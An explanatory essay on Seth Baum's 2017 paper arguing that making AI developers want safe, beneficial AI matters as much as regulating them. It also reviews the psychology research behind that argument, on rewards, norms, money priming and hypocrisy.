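# Seth Baum's case for promoting safe AI through the motivation of AI researchers

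## What did Baum argue in 2017, and what was he responding to?

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* is a paper on AI governance by the risk researcher Seth Baum. It addresses how to get the people who build artificial intelligence to choose designs that are safe and good for society, which Baum shortens to "beneficial AI". Most proposals at the time relied on rules, penalties and rewards. Baum thought it at least as important to make developers want to build beneficial AI, and noted that their reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online on 28 September 2016, in its Open Forum category, and in print in November 2017 (volume 32, issue 4, pages 543 to 551), which is why it is usually dated 2017.

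Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and has directed it since 2011, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). GCRI is a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, such as nuclear war and climate change. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, its AI work focuses mainly on social and governance issues and draws on what the institute has learned from other risks. This paper was the first in GCRI's working paper series, according to its *Working Paper* post. Baum trained in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before taking a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on climate change assessment. From 2010 to 2016 he also held posts at Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, and he credits his time there in the paper's acknowledgements. This background shows in his argument, which borrows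 cases from fields with a longer record, especially environmental protection, because researchers had written little on how to promote beneficial AI. He became an associate editor of *AI & Society* in the year the paper appeared there. His CV marks articles that were not peer-reviewed, and this paper is not marked.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for part of the work. Baum's CV lists one grant from the institute, $100,000 in 2015, for a project on how people might build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and what could make the outcome better or worse. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) profiled the project two days after the paper went online. Baum's team planned to model government safety requirements, among other actions, but he said "we're not exactly sure what policy we would want right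 now". That uncertainty makes AI hard to regulate well, because a rule has to state in advance what a developer must do, while a developer who already wants a safe system can act on whatever researchers learn next.

### The field as Baum saw it

In 2016, Baum complained that AI research aimed mainly at more capable systems and paid little regard to their effects on society. A year or so later, in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), he explained this attitude more fully, tracing it to a norm of intellectual merit that AI shares with the rest of science and engineering. The United States National Science Foundation, for instance, judges funding proposals on both intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning their significance for society, but scientists often treat the impacts as the lesser criterion. Computer scientists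 trained in that norm see their job as advancing the technology and leave its social consequences to others.

Baum had met this attitude himself. Conn's *Transcript* (2016) records a conversation from August of that year between Baum and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI. Baum recalled that when he raised social questions in his engineering days, his fellow engineers listened politely and told him to get back to work. He suggested that the larger obstacle might be people who ignore the issue, since hardly anyone actively opposes work on it. Amodei agreed that he had heard researchers call it someone else's responsibility, but he did not much mind. He said that research is specialised, and that even a large part of the field could take that view as long as enough other people worked on the problem, though too few had a year earlier. This difference matters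 for Baum's whole proposal, because if enough specialists can make AI safe for everyone, there is less need to change what the typical developer wants. Baum is concerned with the people who make the design choices, who may never read the specialists' work.

Baum's picture of the field rests mostly on personal impression. He says that his 2018 account of AI researchers' outlook comes from reading them, watching them and talking with them, and he offers no survey. He also told Amodei that many AI researchers do care about the social impact of their work but are unsure about superintelligence, which strikes them as remote and speculative. His complaint is therefore best read as one about priorities, since the field can neglect a concern that many of its members hold privately. This makes his project look easier, because indifferent or quietly sympathetic people should need less persuading than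 hostile ones.

Baum judged that most proposals for safer AI at the time were extrinsic, meaning that they would impose constraints or incentives on developers from outside. In a note, he cites Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AI and a 2015 research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. He found mostly extrinsic measures in both. He names one notable exception, a 2015 interview in *Science* titled *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, in which Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, spoke of changing "how practitioners define what they do".

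Russell wanted students to learn to treat human values as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment, according to Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* (2015). Baum, talking to Amodei, preferred Russell's comparison with civil engineers, who simply call their work building bridges, not building "bridges that don't fall down". On this view, safety is part of competent work, whether or not the law requires it.

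Both comparisons make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. A fusion reactor that cannot contain its plasma produces no power, so nobody has to persuade fusion researchers to care about containment. An AI system with a poor grasp of human values may still sell very well. Civil engineers take professional pride in their work, but they also work under building codes, licensing and liability, and it is hard to say which of these keeps bridges safe. The bridge example shows that a profession can make safety part of its self-image, but not that it can do so without outside rules.

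### From safe designs to willing developers

Baum (2017) starts from the difference between the technical challenge of inventing safe AI designs and the social challenge of getting developers to use them. A safety technique protects people only if developers use it. Baum addresses only the social challenge, and he intends his argument to apply to every kind of AI, from software already used in medicine, cars and drones to a possible superintelligence.

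Baum then divides the ways of promoting beneficial AI into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives meant to move developers towards beneficial AI even if they do not want it. Constraints require or forbid certain designs, while incentives encourage or discourage them. Extrinsic measures commonly take the form of government regulations and institutional policies. Intrinsic measures try to make developers want beneficial AI, for example by cultivating norms among them or choosing messengers they respect. Baum cites a 2012 article by Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff on climate change and moral judgement for this distinction.

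Baum reasons that extrinsic measures are generally aimed at unwilling developers, because willing ones would not need them. Someone therefore has to check compliance and punish violations. He remarks in a note that rewards are easier to administer than penalties, because AI groups will come forward to claim a reward but will try to avoid a penalty. But incentives do not always overcome resistance. American environmentalists long favoured pollution taxes and similar incentives because industry disliked constraints, and industry has largely managed to avoid the taxes as well.

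The presumption that developers are unwilling is a little too broad. A company may want to spend more time on safety but hurry because it expects a less careful rival to release first. Such a company could welcome a rule that binds both. Baum's word "generally" leaves room for this case, but the case is important because the rule would serve a motive the developer already has.

People react to being regulated, and Baum calls these reactions the "intrinsic aspects of extrinsic measures". They can help a measure succeed. Baum observes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Reactions can also make a measure worse than no measure at all. Baum gives the example of a constitutional amendment to ban burning the American flag, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning, because burning a flag would become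 a protest against government repression of free speech. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Baum's concern that AI regulation would lead researchers to look for ways around it.

These examples do not carry equal weight. Baum presents the success of dog-fouling laws as a fact, but the flag-burning effect only as something people sometimes believe, about an amendment that the United States has never adopted. Neither case closely resembles AI development. A dog owner acts in front of neighbours, who can disapprove on the spot, whereas a developer makes most design choices inside a company where no outsider is watching. Flag burners want an audience, but a developer who resents a safety rule would presumably prefer not to have one and comply on paper while changing as little as possible. Backlash in AI might therefore be much harder to see, which would make it harder to measure and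 harder for a regulator to correct.

In his notes, Baum raises a problem with penalties imposed after a technology is complete. A penalty deters a developer only if it is large enough to outweigh the gain and somebody is likely to collect it. Both conditions can fail for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, because perhaps no penalty could compensate for the damage and, in the extreme case, nobody would be left alive to impose one. Liability after the fact is then least likely to deter the developers of the most dangerous systems. The problem does not affect measures that act earlier, such as an inspection during development or a ban on a dangerous design.

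The other complication concerns social sanctions, such as the disapproval of colleagues. Baum classes these as extrinsic because they are incentives that use a social penalty, but adds that they can also cultivate norms. In his summary for general readers, he describes extrinsic measures as coming from outside AI communities, yet colleagues' disapproval comes from inside. It must therefore count as extrinsic under the other half of his definition, because it can work on people who do not want beneficial AI. Yet he also lists stigma, which is social disapproval attached to a practice or technology, among the dedicated intrinsic measures. The same stigma can lead a developer to avoid a design for fear of what others will think, or to find the design distasteful. The distinction classifies the ways a measure works on people better than it classifies the measures themselves, which makes it awkward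 to ask which class of measures matters more.

### How strong the claim is

Baum nevertheless makes that comparison. Earlier research concentrates on extrinsic measures, he writes, "but intrinsic measures are at least as important". This claim would hold even if the two were equally important. It also concerns importance rather than effectiveness. A measure may be important because other measures depend on it, even if it would achieve little alone.

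The reason Baum gives in his next sentence is that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. One real case is enough to show that this can happen, and the dog-fouling laws will do if he has described them correctly. But this shows only that intrinsic *factors* matter, and his conclusion is about intrinsic *measures*. A regulator who consults developers and then drafts a rule they find reasonable has taken intrinsic factors seriously without launching a campaign to change anyone's norms. To show that such campaigns deserve equal standing with regulation, Baum needs further evidence that they change what developers do, and he looks for it in psychology and legal scholarship, mostly from outside AI. He must also assume that AI tends to turn out better for society when more researchers aim at that result, an assumption he states explicitly in the 2018 paper and calls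 reasonable.

Baum's final, more modest recommendation is that efforts to promote beneficial AI must take intrinsic factors into account by studying the social psychology of AI research communities. One can accept this without accepting his comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic measures, and someone committed to regulation has as much reason to accept it as anyone.

Neither Baum's abstract nor his summary ranks intrinsic and extrinsic measures by effectiveness, although *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes him as "wary of regulation" and says he argues that intrinsic measures are "more likely to be effective". In the summary he advises designing extrinsic measures for AI with developers' reactions in mind, which is advice for someone who intends to use them. The review also reports that he recommends combinations of the two approaches as well as purely intrinsic ones, and in 2018 Baum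 listed policy among the ways to improve AI's effects on society, alongside social norms and technical research. Someone who believes that norms work better than regulation has a reason to move money and effort from regulation to persuasion, whereas someone who follows only what Baum wrote would keep drafting rules, find out beforehand how developers are likely to take them, and put at least as much thought into what those developers want.

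## What does the paper recommend?

Baum's advice to consider developers' reactions when designing rules is mainly for the governments and institutions that impose them. Anyone whom AI developers will listen to can use his other recommendations, the "dedicated intrinsic measures": cultivating social norms, using messengers whom developers respect, framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to developers, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial. He says there are other such measures, and his reference list suggests one, the use of cognitive dissonance.

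### Rules that developers will accept

Baum cites the legal scholar Robert Cooter, who described in a 2000 article how laws can influence people through expression and internalisation, as well as by deterring them with penalties. Expression means that people learn from a law what their community expects of them. Internalisation means that they adopt the standard as their own. Expression or internalisation presumably explains why some dog owners clean up after their dogs even when no warden is in sight. To get a similar response from AI developers, a regulator has to know which demands they already think reasonable.

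*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) provides some of this information through a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences. A strong majority wanted the field to prioritize safety research and its institutions to review work before publication. A regulator who asked for something close to such a review would find researchers already partly receptive.

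In his 2018 paper, Baum takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses to word policy for fast-changing technology broadly, for example by telling developers to pick whichever design would do society more good. A rule like this would still apply as the technology changes, but it would leave much of the judgement to developers. Willing developers will probably welcome this, but unwilling ones can exploit it, since almost any design is beneficial on some reading. General wording therefore works best where the intrinsic measures have already succeeded. Baum also wants AI experts in permanent government posts, so that policy fits the technology and does not accidentally restrict beneficial AI. Industry pays far better, but he hopes that strong norms will lead some experts to forgo the higher salary.

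A regulator must also choose between rewards and penalties. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) proposes that rewards raise developers' intrinsic motivation, that sanctions lower it, and that motivated developers do more to account for their systems without being asked. It recommends bug bounties, which are payments for finding flaws, and suggests extending them to faults such as bias. Its model is theoretical and derived from general psychology, so these claims are hypotheses for a regulator to test. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a technology race in which winners gain far more than the rest. Punishment could slow down unsafe participants, but it could also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding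 safe participants sped up development and kept their choices safe. Rewards may therefore be worth using even if they don't change developers' motives.

### Norms and the people who spread them

Baum uses "cultivating a norm" to mean making it normal for AI researchers to seek to benefit society through their work. He argues that persuading many researchers together will often be more effective than persuading them one at a time. As the norm spreads, more people are available to work on beneficial designs and fewer oppose them.

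Baum also expects such norms to last. He compares them to the norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and to the slow advance of interdisciplinary research within universities. If norms in AI are as durable, researchers who learn to care about the effects of today's systems will still care when far more powerful ones arrive. But laws backed the norms against slavery, racism and sexism for much of their history, so the durability of those norms is weaker evidence for intrinsic measures alone than it seems.

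In some circles the existing norm may be the opposite. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the people building it go to parties and brag about it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This is an opponent's anecdote, but it suggests that anyone trying to build a safety norm would have to change what earns admiration among colleagues.

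Developers are more likely to listen to people they respect, so the choice of messenger matters. In the 2021 survey, respondents placed high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A regulator choosing a spokesman would therefore do well to start with a scientific body, although trusting an organisation to serve the public interest is not quite the same as taking its advice about one's own design.

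Researchers who accept the message can also put pressure on their employers. Belfield (2020) surveyed six years of activism by the AI community and attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and to the high bargaining power of skilled workers, who were scarce and in demand. A norm that starts as an intrinsic measure among researchers can therefore become an extrinsic one for their company, because managers who do not share it still need the staff who do. This pressure will weaken if AI talent becomes plentiful.

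### Framing, and the case against an "arms race"

Baum advised in 2018 that messages to AI researchers should open with problems they already accept as real, such as discrimination, military uses and the safety of medical AI and self-driving cars. Conn, who watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues. A message that opens with superintelligence may lose such researchers at once. Starting with near-term problems need not mean abandoning long-term ones, since some actions address both, as Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

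As a demonstration in his 2018 paper, Baum rewrote a passage from a *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft. Crawford had argued that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems already cause. In Baum's version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as a pure intellectual triumph, and discrimination, unsafe cars and a possible threat to humanity are all reasons for concern. Readers who disagree about which danger is worst can accept this version, but Crawford's supporters would have to drop her main complaint, that fear of superintelligence draws attention from the other concerns.

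According to a reader's review from December 2016, Baum advises against speaking of an "AI arms race" in the 2017 paper because this framing harms a culture of safety. Baum cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that suggests why. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The danger can grow with the enmity between the teams, because a team that dreads a rival's victory will take greater risks to prevent it. Talk of an arms race presents rivals as enemies, so it may increase this enmity.

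Later work mostly supports the worry, but it is better evidence about politics than about developers. For *Mainframes*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, although their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Writers mostly described AI this way to explain events. In the United States, those who did so to call for change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. CSET also warns that belief in an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety, but counting articles cannot test that.

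Others describe the race framing in lobbying. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) says leading laboratories and their investors went from promising benefits for all humanity to presenting AI as a zero-sum contest in about two years. She argues that the new message wins government support but gives China a reason to race. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, accuses the companies of exploiting fear of China to block safety checks. None of this shows that developers who hear about a race test their systems less thoroughly. Baum's advice depends on this effect, which Han and colleagues treat as a possibility whether or not the race is real.

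*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries are competing to adopt military AI but denies that this is an arms race in the traditional sense. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget and described the contest as one of adoption. These arguments make Baum's advice easier to follow, because a speaker can avoid the phrase "arms race" without leaving out anything true. However, they concern armed forces, and most advances in AI come from companies, whose rivalry does not show up in a defence budget. A laboratory a few weeks ahead of its competitor will feel pressure whether or not people call the rivalry a race.

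Avoiding the phrase may not be enough. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine itself drives nations to compete, since each wants to benefit from the machine and control it. If so, a campaigner who stresses the dangers of superintelligence may help to start a race even if they never mention one.

### The military and the car industry as allies

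The same 2016 review reports that Baum named the military and the car industry as possible forces for a safety culture. Both choices are plausible, though they seem odd in an argument against arms races. Each uses machines that can kill people when they malfunction, and each buys or builds AI, so it can demand reliability from suppliers who might not otherwise offer it. Baum cites a 2016 *Fortune* article about Silicon Valley and Detroit competing to build self-driving cars. A software company that wants to sell to a car maker has to satisfy engineers who have spent their careers on brakes and crash tests, and it may adopt some of their habits.

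The case for the military is weaker. A commander has good reason to reject a weapon that might fire on his own troops. But the researchers in the 2021 survey distrusted national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected less to other military work, especially logistics. A defence ministry could therefore be useful as a demanding customer for logistics software and still be very badly placed to persuade researchers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, also casts doubt on the ministry as a customer. It argues that talk of an arms race has served to justify military AI that falls short of the standards long applied to nuclear systems. If so, Baum can rely on the military to support safety only as long as its leaders do not believe the arms-race framing he warns against.

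### Stigma and cognitive dissonance

Stigma makes developers reluctant to be associated with a design. Baum cites John Borrie's 2014 article on how a humanitarian framing of nuclear weapons supports the case for banning them, with the framing coming before the ban. Leahy described a similar sequence for superintelligence when he told the Canadian committee that openly acknowledging the risks is among "the first steps to stigmatizing and potentially outlawing" its development. Praise and criticism can also change how companies perceive risks and opportunities, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that responds only to protect its sales will presumably make less effort once the criticism eases.

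Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their conduct contradicts what they profess. Baum cites a 1992 study that used it to encourage water conservation and a 2008 review of "hypocrisy methods". Psychologists using these methods usually ask people to publicly endorse a practice and then remind them of times they failed to follow it, so that they change their behaviour to relieve the discomfort. An AI researcher might sign a statement in favour of safety testing and then be asked how thoroughly she tested her last system. This should suit a field in which many people privately care about social impact but do little about it. However, the researcher could also relieve her discomfort by deciding that her system was harmless. Baum's references include Ziva Kunda's work on this kind of motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing oneself into convenient conclusions.

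### An illustration: testing before release

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is about to release a system that suggests drug doses to hospital staff, and the government requires the laboratory to test it for hazards first.

Suppose the government only issues a list of twenty tests and a fine for skipping any. The laboratory gives the list to a compliance team, which adjusts the system until it passes. An engineer then notices that the system sometimes misreads a dose when a doctor's note mixes two units. None of the tests covers this fault, and the law does not require her to report it. Reporting it would delay the release, so she says nothing, and hospitals receive a faulty system that passed all twenty tests.

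Now suppose the government first asks researchers whom the laboratory's staff admire to help write the rule. Following Baum's advice to design rules with reactions in mind, they remove the tests that developers would find pointless and add a general duty to look for serious hazards and report them. The same researchers then act as respected messengers, explaining the rule to the field as ordinary good engineering, without mentioning beating a rival. A professional society declares that competent teams test before release, and well-known teams start describing their tests publicly, so the norm covers both what developers ought to do and what they usually do. Untested releases become slightly embarrassing, a mild form of stigma. The head of the laboratory has signed the society's declaration, and he feels some dissonance when the society asks him to present his own record. The engineer finds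 the same fault and reports it, because she and her colleagues now regard that as part of the job.

The second version keeps the fine, which is still useful. If a manager who does not share the norm wants to overrule her, the engineer can point to the law. The story also makes Baum's argument look stronger than it should, because the second rule covers the fault and the first does not. Perhaps the general duty would have been enough without any persuasion. Testing this would require imposing the same duty on two sets of laboratories and adding the norm-building in only one.

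### Where the measures get in each other's way

Stigma is the measure most likely to undermine the others. If critics had spent the previous year calling the laboratory's staff reckless, the researchers whom those staff admire might have refused to help with the rule, or lost their colleagues' respect by agreeing. The staff would also find it hard to accept advice about good engineering from people who had just insulted them. It would be safer to direct the disapproval at a practice, such as releasing without tests, and to wait until most developers already follow the better one. Those who still release untested systems would then be out of step with their colleagues. The drawback is that stigma would be used only when it is least needed.

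Strong disapproval can also lead critics to leave the discussion. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, links this withdrawal to a tendency to treat AI as a moral question. People who refuse to deal with AI companies cannot help draft the companies' testing rules, so the laboratory in the example would hear mainly from people already comfortable with it.

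Norms can also exclude people. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asks how a field can build strong norms for beneficial AI without preserving rigid or biased ones, and how more people can come to see themselves as insiders in the debate. In the example, admired researchers write the rule, and they will tend to think of the hazards they already know about. A hospital pharmacist would probably have spotted the problem with mixed units sooner, but few AI developers would recognise her name.

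## Does the psychology behind the paper hold up?

Baum draws on research from other fields, including experiments with students, householders and swimmers, as well as legal theories of how rules change habits. Most of these experiments predate the replication crisis of the 2010s, when psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results.

### Payment and interest in a task

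Baum cites Edward Deci's 1971 article on how payment affects people's interest in a task they already enjoy. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe its three experiments in *Beyond Reinforcement*. In the first, 24 students assembled three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then told them in the third that the money had run out. In each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes while an observer secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles, with magazines within reach. Between the first and last sessions, this time fell further among the students who had been paid.

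In the second experiment, at a college newspaper, Deci paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster and the paid team hardly improved. In the third, he repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money, and the students who received praise kept their interest while the others lost some of theirs.

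Deci proposed that payment changes how people see their own reasons. A student who began because the puzzles were interesting comes to feel she is doing them for the money, so she has less reason to go on without it. Praising her skill at puzzles avoids this, provided the praise does not press her to continue.

These results are weak. The puzzle result was only marginally significant, and there were only eight headline writers, so one bored or busy person could have produced the difference. Richard Ryan and colleagues concede that a leading journal would very likely reject the article today, even though Ryan and Deci built a theory of motivation on this work.

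The later evidence is much better. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 studies. Rewards for working on a task reduced people's later free choice of it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28, while positive feedback increased free choice by 0.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means that about two thirds of unrewarded people score higher than the average rewarded person. Rewards reduced people's reported interest less than their free choice, and tended to reduce motivation less in college students than in children, so the effect on professional engineers may be smaller still.

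The wording of praise also matters. In one experiment that Deci and colleagues review, people who were told "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" ended up less motivated than people who were told only their scores and that they had done well above average. A professional society that wants to encourage careful laboratories would therefore do better to tell them how well they tested than to tell them to keep up the good work.

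Not everyone accepted the finding. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a 1994 meta-analysis that the effect was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that this analysis was seriously flawed. Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, consider the danger in ordinary workplaces "more smoke than fire". Deci was defending his own discovery, so a meta-analysis by other psychologists is especially useful here.

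In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) reviewed 40 years of research on more than 200,000 people. They found that intrinsic motivation went with better performance whether or not people also received incentives. The link was weaker when incentives were tied directly to performance and stronger when they were tied to it loosely. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. These are correlations, so they do not prove that raising someone's motivation would improve her work. But they suit Baum's purpose better than the puzzle experiments do, because safety testing depends so much on quality, and a developer who earns a bonus per test can easily run many tests that find nothing.

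This research counts against the 2024 model in which rewards raise developers' intrinsic motivation and only sanctions lower it. A bug bounty is a tangible reward that people expect in advance, which is the type that tends to undermine interest. It may still be worth paying, because Deci measured what people do once the money stops and never denied that it gets them to do things while it lasts. Crowding out is the weakening of a person's own motivation by an outside reward or penalty. Because permanent bounties and standing fines do not stop, crowding out is a greater danger with temporary schemes, such as a three-year grant programme for safety work, and with hazards that the scheme does not cover.

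### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Psychologists usually call motivation intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable. *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) describes the standard distinction as between play, an end in itself, and work, a means to some other end, and questions whether this is adequate. Baum uses "intrinsic" much more broadly, to include a developer who wants beneficial AI but enjoys none of the work it involves.

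Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed from the early experiments, treats most of these motives as extrinsic. It places motives on a scale from complete outside control to pure interest. Outside demands that people have internalised fall in between, whether people feel them only as guilt or shame or hold them as their own values. Deci and Ryan (1987) stress that the pressure controlling a person can come from within her as well as from other people. An engineer could test a system before release for any of the following reasons.

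| Her reason for testing | In self-determination theory | In Baum's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The law fines her employer otherwise | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Her colleagues would disapprove | Extrinsic | Extrinsic as a sanction, though he lists stigma among intrinsic measures |
| She would feel ashamed not to | Extrinsic, partly internalised | Intrinsic, if the shame makes her want a safe system |
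| She thinks patients ought to be safe | Extrinsic, fully internalised | Intrinsic |
| She enjoys hunting for faults | Intrinsic | Intrinsic only if she also wants the system to be safe |

Deci's puzzle experiments apply to engineers who enjoy hunting for faults. But Baum mostly wants engineers who believe patients ought to be safe, and we can't tell from those experiments whether a fine would weaken that belief.

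Other research comes closer. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello with toddlers of about 20 months, who readily picked up things an adult had dropped. Those given a toy for helping later helped less than those given praise or no response. The legal scholar Atiq cites a substantial body of research in which payments and sanctions appear to undermine civic duty and moral concern. The definition of *motivation crowding* from IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also covers actions people take because of a norm.

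The best-known case comes from a 2000 article by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff, and the fine let them treat lateness as a service they could buy. A rich AI company might likewise treat a modest fine for skipping tests as the price of skipping them.

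There is some evidence for crowding out in Baum's wider sense, but it is less systematic than the evidence about enjoyable tasks. The division of motives into intrinsic and extrinsic is also disputed. Sugden (2023), in *Self-realisation and usefulness*, criticises self-determination theory for this division and for its emphasis on self-realisation. An engineer who takes satisfaction in making something useful to a hospital, for example, is hard to place in either category.

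### Reminders of money

Baum's reference list also includes a 2006 article in *Science* by Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode, who reported nine experiments on the effects of merely thinking about money. In one, students unscrambled phrases, some of them working with phrases about money, and could later donate part of the $2 they had received. Those given the money phrases donated 39% of it, compared with 67% for the others. If such effects were reliable, a bonus for safe design might make developers less cooperative simply by bringing money to mind.

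The money experiments have not proved reliable. *The Effect of Money Priming on Self-Focus in the Imitation-Inhibition Task* cites three articles reporting failed replications, and a 2016 meta-analysis suggesting that selective reporting may have biased the 2006 findings. The largest of these replications, by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2014, had more than 6,000 participants and found practically no effect. But it tested whether reminders of money make people more supportive of the existing social order, so it is only indirect evidence about helpfulness.

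*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments were more likely to be published than failed ones, so the true average is probably lower. The effect was largest in laboratory studies where participants handled money and the researchers measured behaviour. Lodder and colleagues call for large replications with methods registered in advance.

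More general research on priming, the use of subtle cues to influence behaviour, is somewhat more supportive. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, reports a moderate effect across many kinds of cue, even after corrections for bias. But no correction can fully make up for missing studies that found no effect, and an average over many cues cannot establish the particular claim about money. This does little damage to Baum's case, since none of the measures in his summary depends on that claim.

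### Neighbours and electricity

Baum's emphasis on norms has better support. In a 2007 article that he cites, Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notices on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, giving each household's electricity use and the average for its neighbours. Households that had used more than the average cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89, apparently because they learned they had been more careful than necessary. On other households' notices, the researchers also drew a smiling face for low consumption or a frowning one for high consumption. With the smiling face, the increase among low users almost disappeared.

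People learn from the average what others do (a descriptive norm) and from the face what others approve of (an injunctive norm). A campaign for AI safety could backfire as the plain notice did. If a professional society publishes the average time that laboratories spend on testing, a laboratory that spends twice as long may decide to test less. The society should therefore praise the careful laboratories when it publishes the figure.

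Energy companies later sent similar comparisons to millions of homes. In 2011, Hunt Allcott analysed trials with about 600,000 households and found that the reports reduced electricity use by 2% on average. The reduction was about 6% among the heaviest users and close to zero among the lightest. In 2014, he and Todd Rogers found that when companies stopped the reports after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. This gives some support to Baum's expectation that norms last, although the savings may also have lasted because households had bought more efficient appliances, such as refrigerators.

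In 2015 Allcott compared 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, and found that results from the first ten greatly overstated how well the reports worked in the rest. Companies in environmentally minded areas had adopted the reports early, and their customers responded more strongly. Similarly, a safety campaign tested at laboratories that volunteer for it will probably work less well at others. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found in 2013 that the reports worked two to four times better on political liberals than on conservatives, and that conservatives were more likely to say they disliked them. This fits Baum's advice to study an audience before trying to persuade it.

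### Hypocrisy and shorter showers

The water study that Baum cites, published in 1992 by Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues, involved 80 women leaving a university swimming pool in California. The researchers asked some of them questions that reminded them how they had wasted water, and asked some to sign a poster urging others to take shorter showers. A quarter of the women did both, a quarter did neither, and the rest did only one. An observer in the changing room then timed their showers. Women who did both showered for about 220 seconds on average, against 302 for those who did neither.

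Dickerson and colleagues attributed the difference to dissonance, since only the women who had done both had reason to feel like hypocrites. However, the women who had only answered the questions or only signed the poster averaged about 248 seconds. They did not differ significantly from the untreated group, but with 20 women in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Perhaps a reminder or a signature accounts for much of the difference and hypocrisy adds a little. The observer also timed only one shower, a few minutes after the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

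In 2019, Daniel Priolo and colleagues combined three decades of hypocrisy experiments and found effects on both intentions and behaviour. A test published in 2024 has since weakened the evidence for dissonance theory as a whole. David Vaidis and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, most of them arguing for a position they opposed. According to the theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than people who feel they have no choice, because only the first group has to justify what it wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between the two. Both groups did move towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance could explain that shift, but so could the possibility that arguing for a view brings good arguments for it to mind.

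This test did not involve hypocrisy, so it does not refute the shower study. It is a bigger problem for the account in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which says Baum hopes that reminding researchers of their public statements may cause them to believe they want safe AI. Dickerson and colleagues measured people's showers rather than their beliefs. Their study gives some reason to think a reminder can get people to act on a value they already hold, but much less to think it can give them a new one.

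### How a law can change a norm

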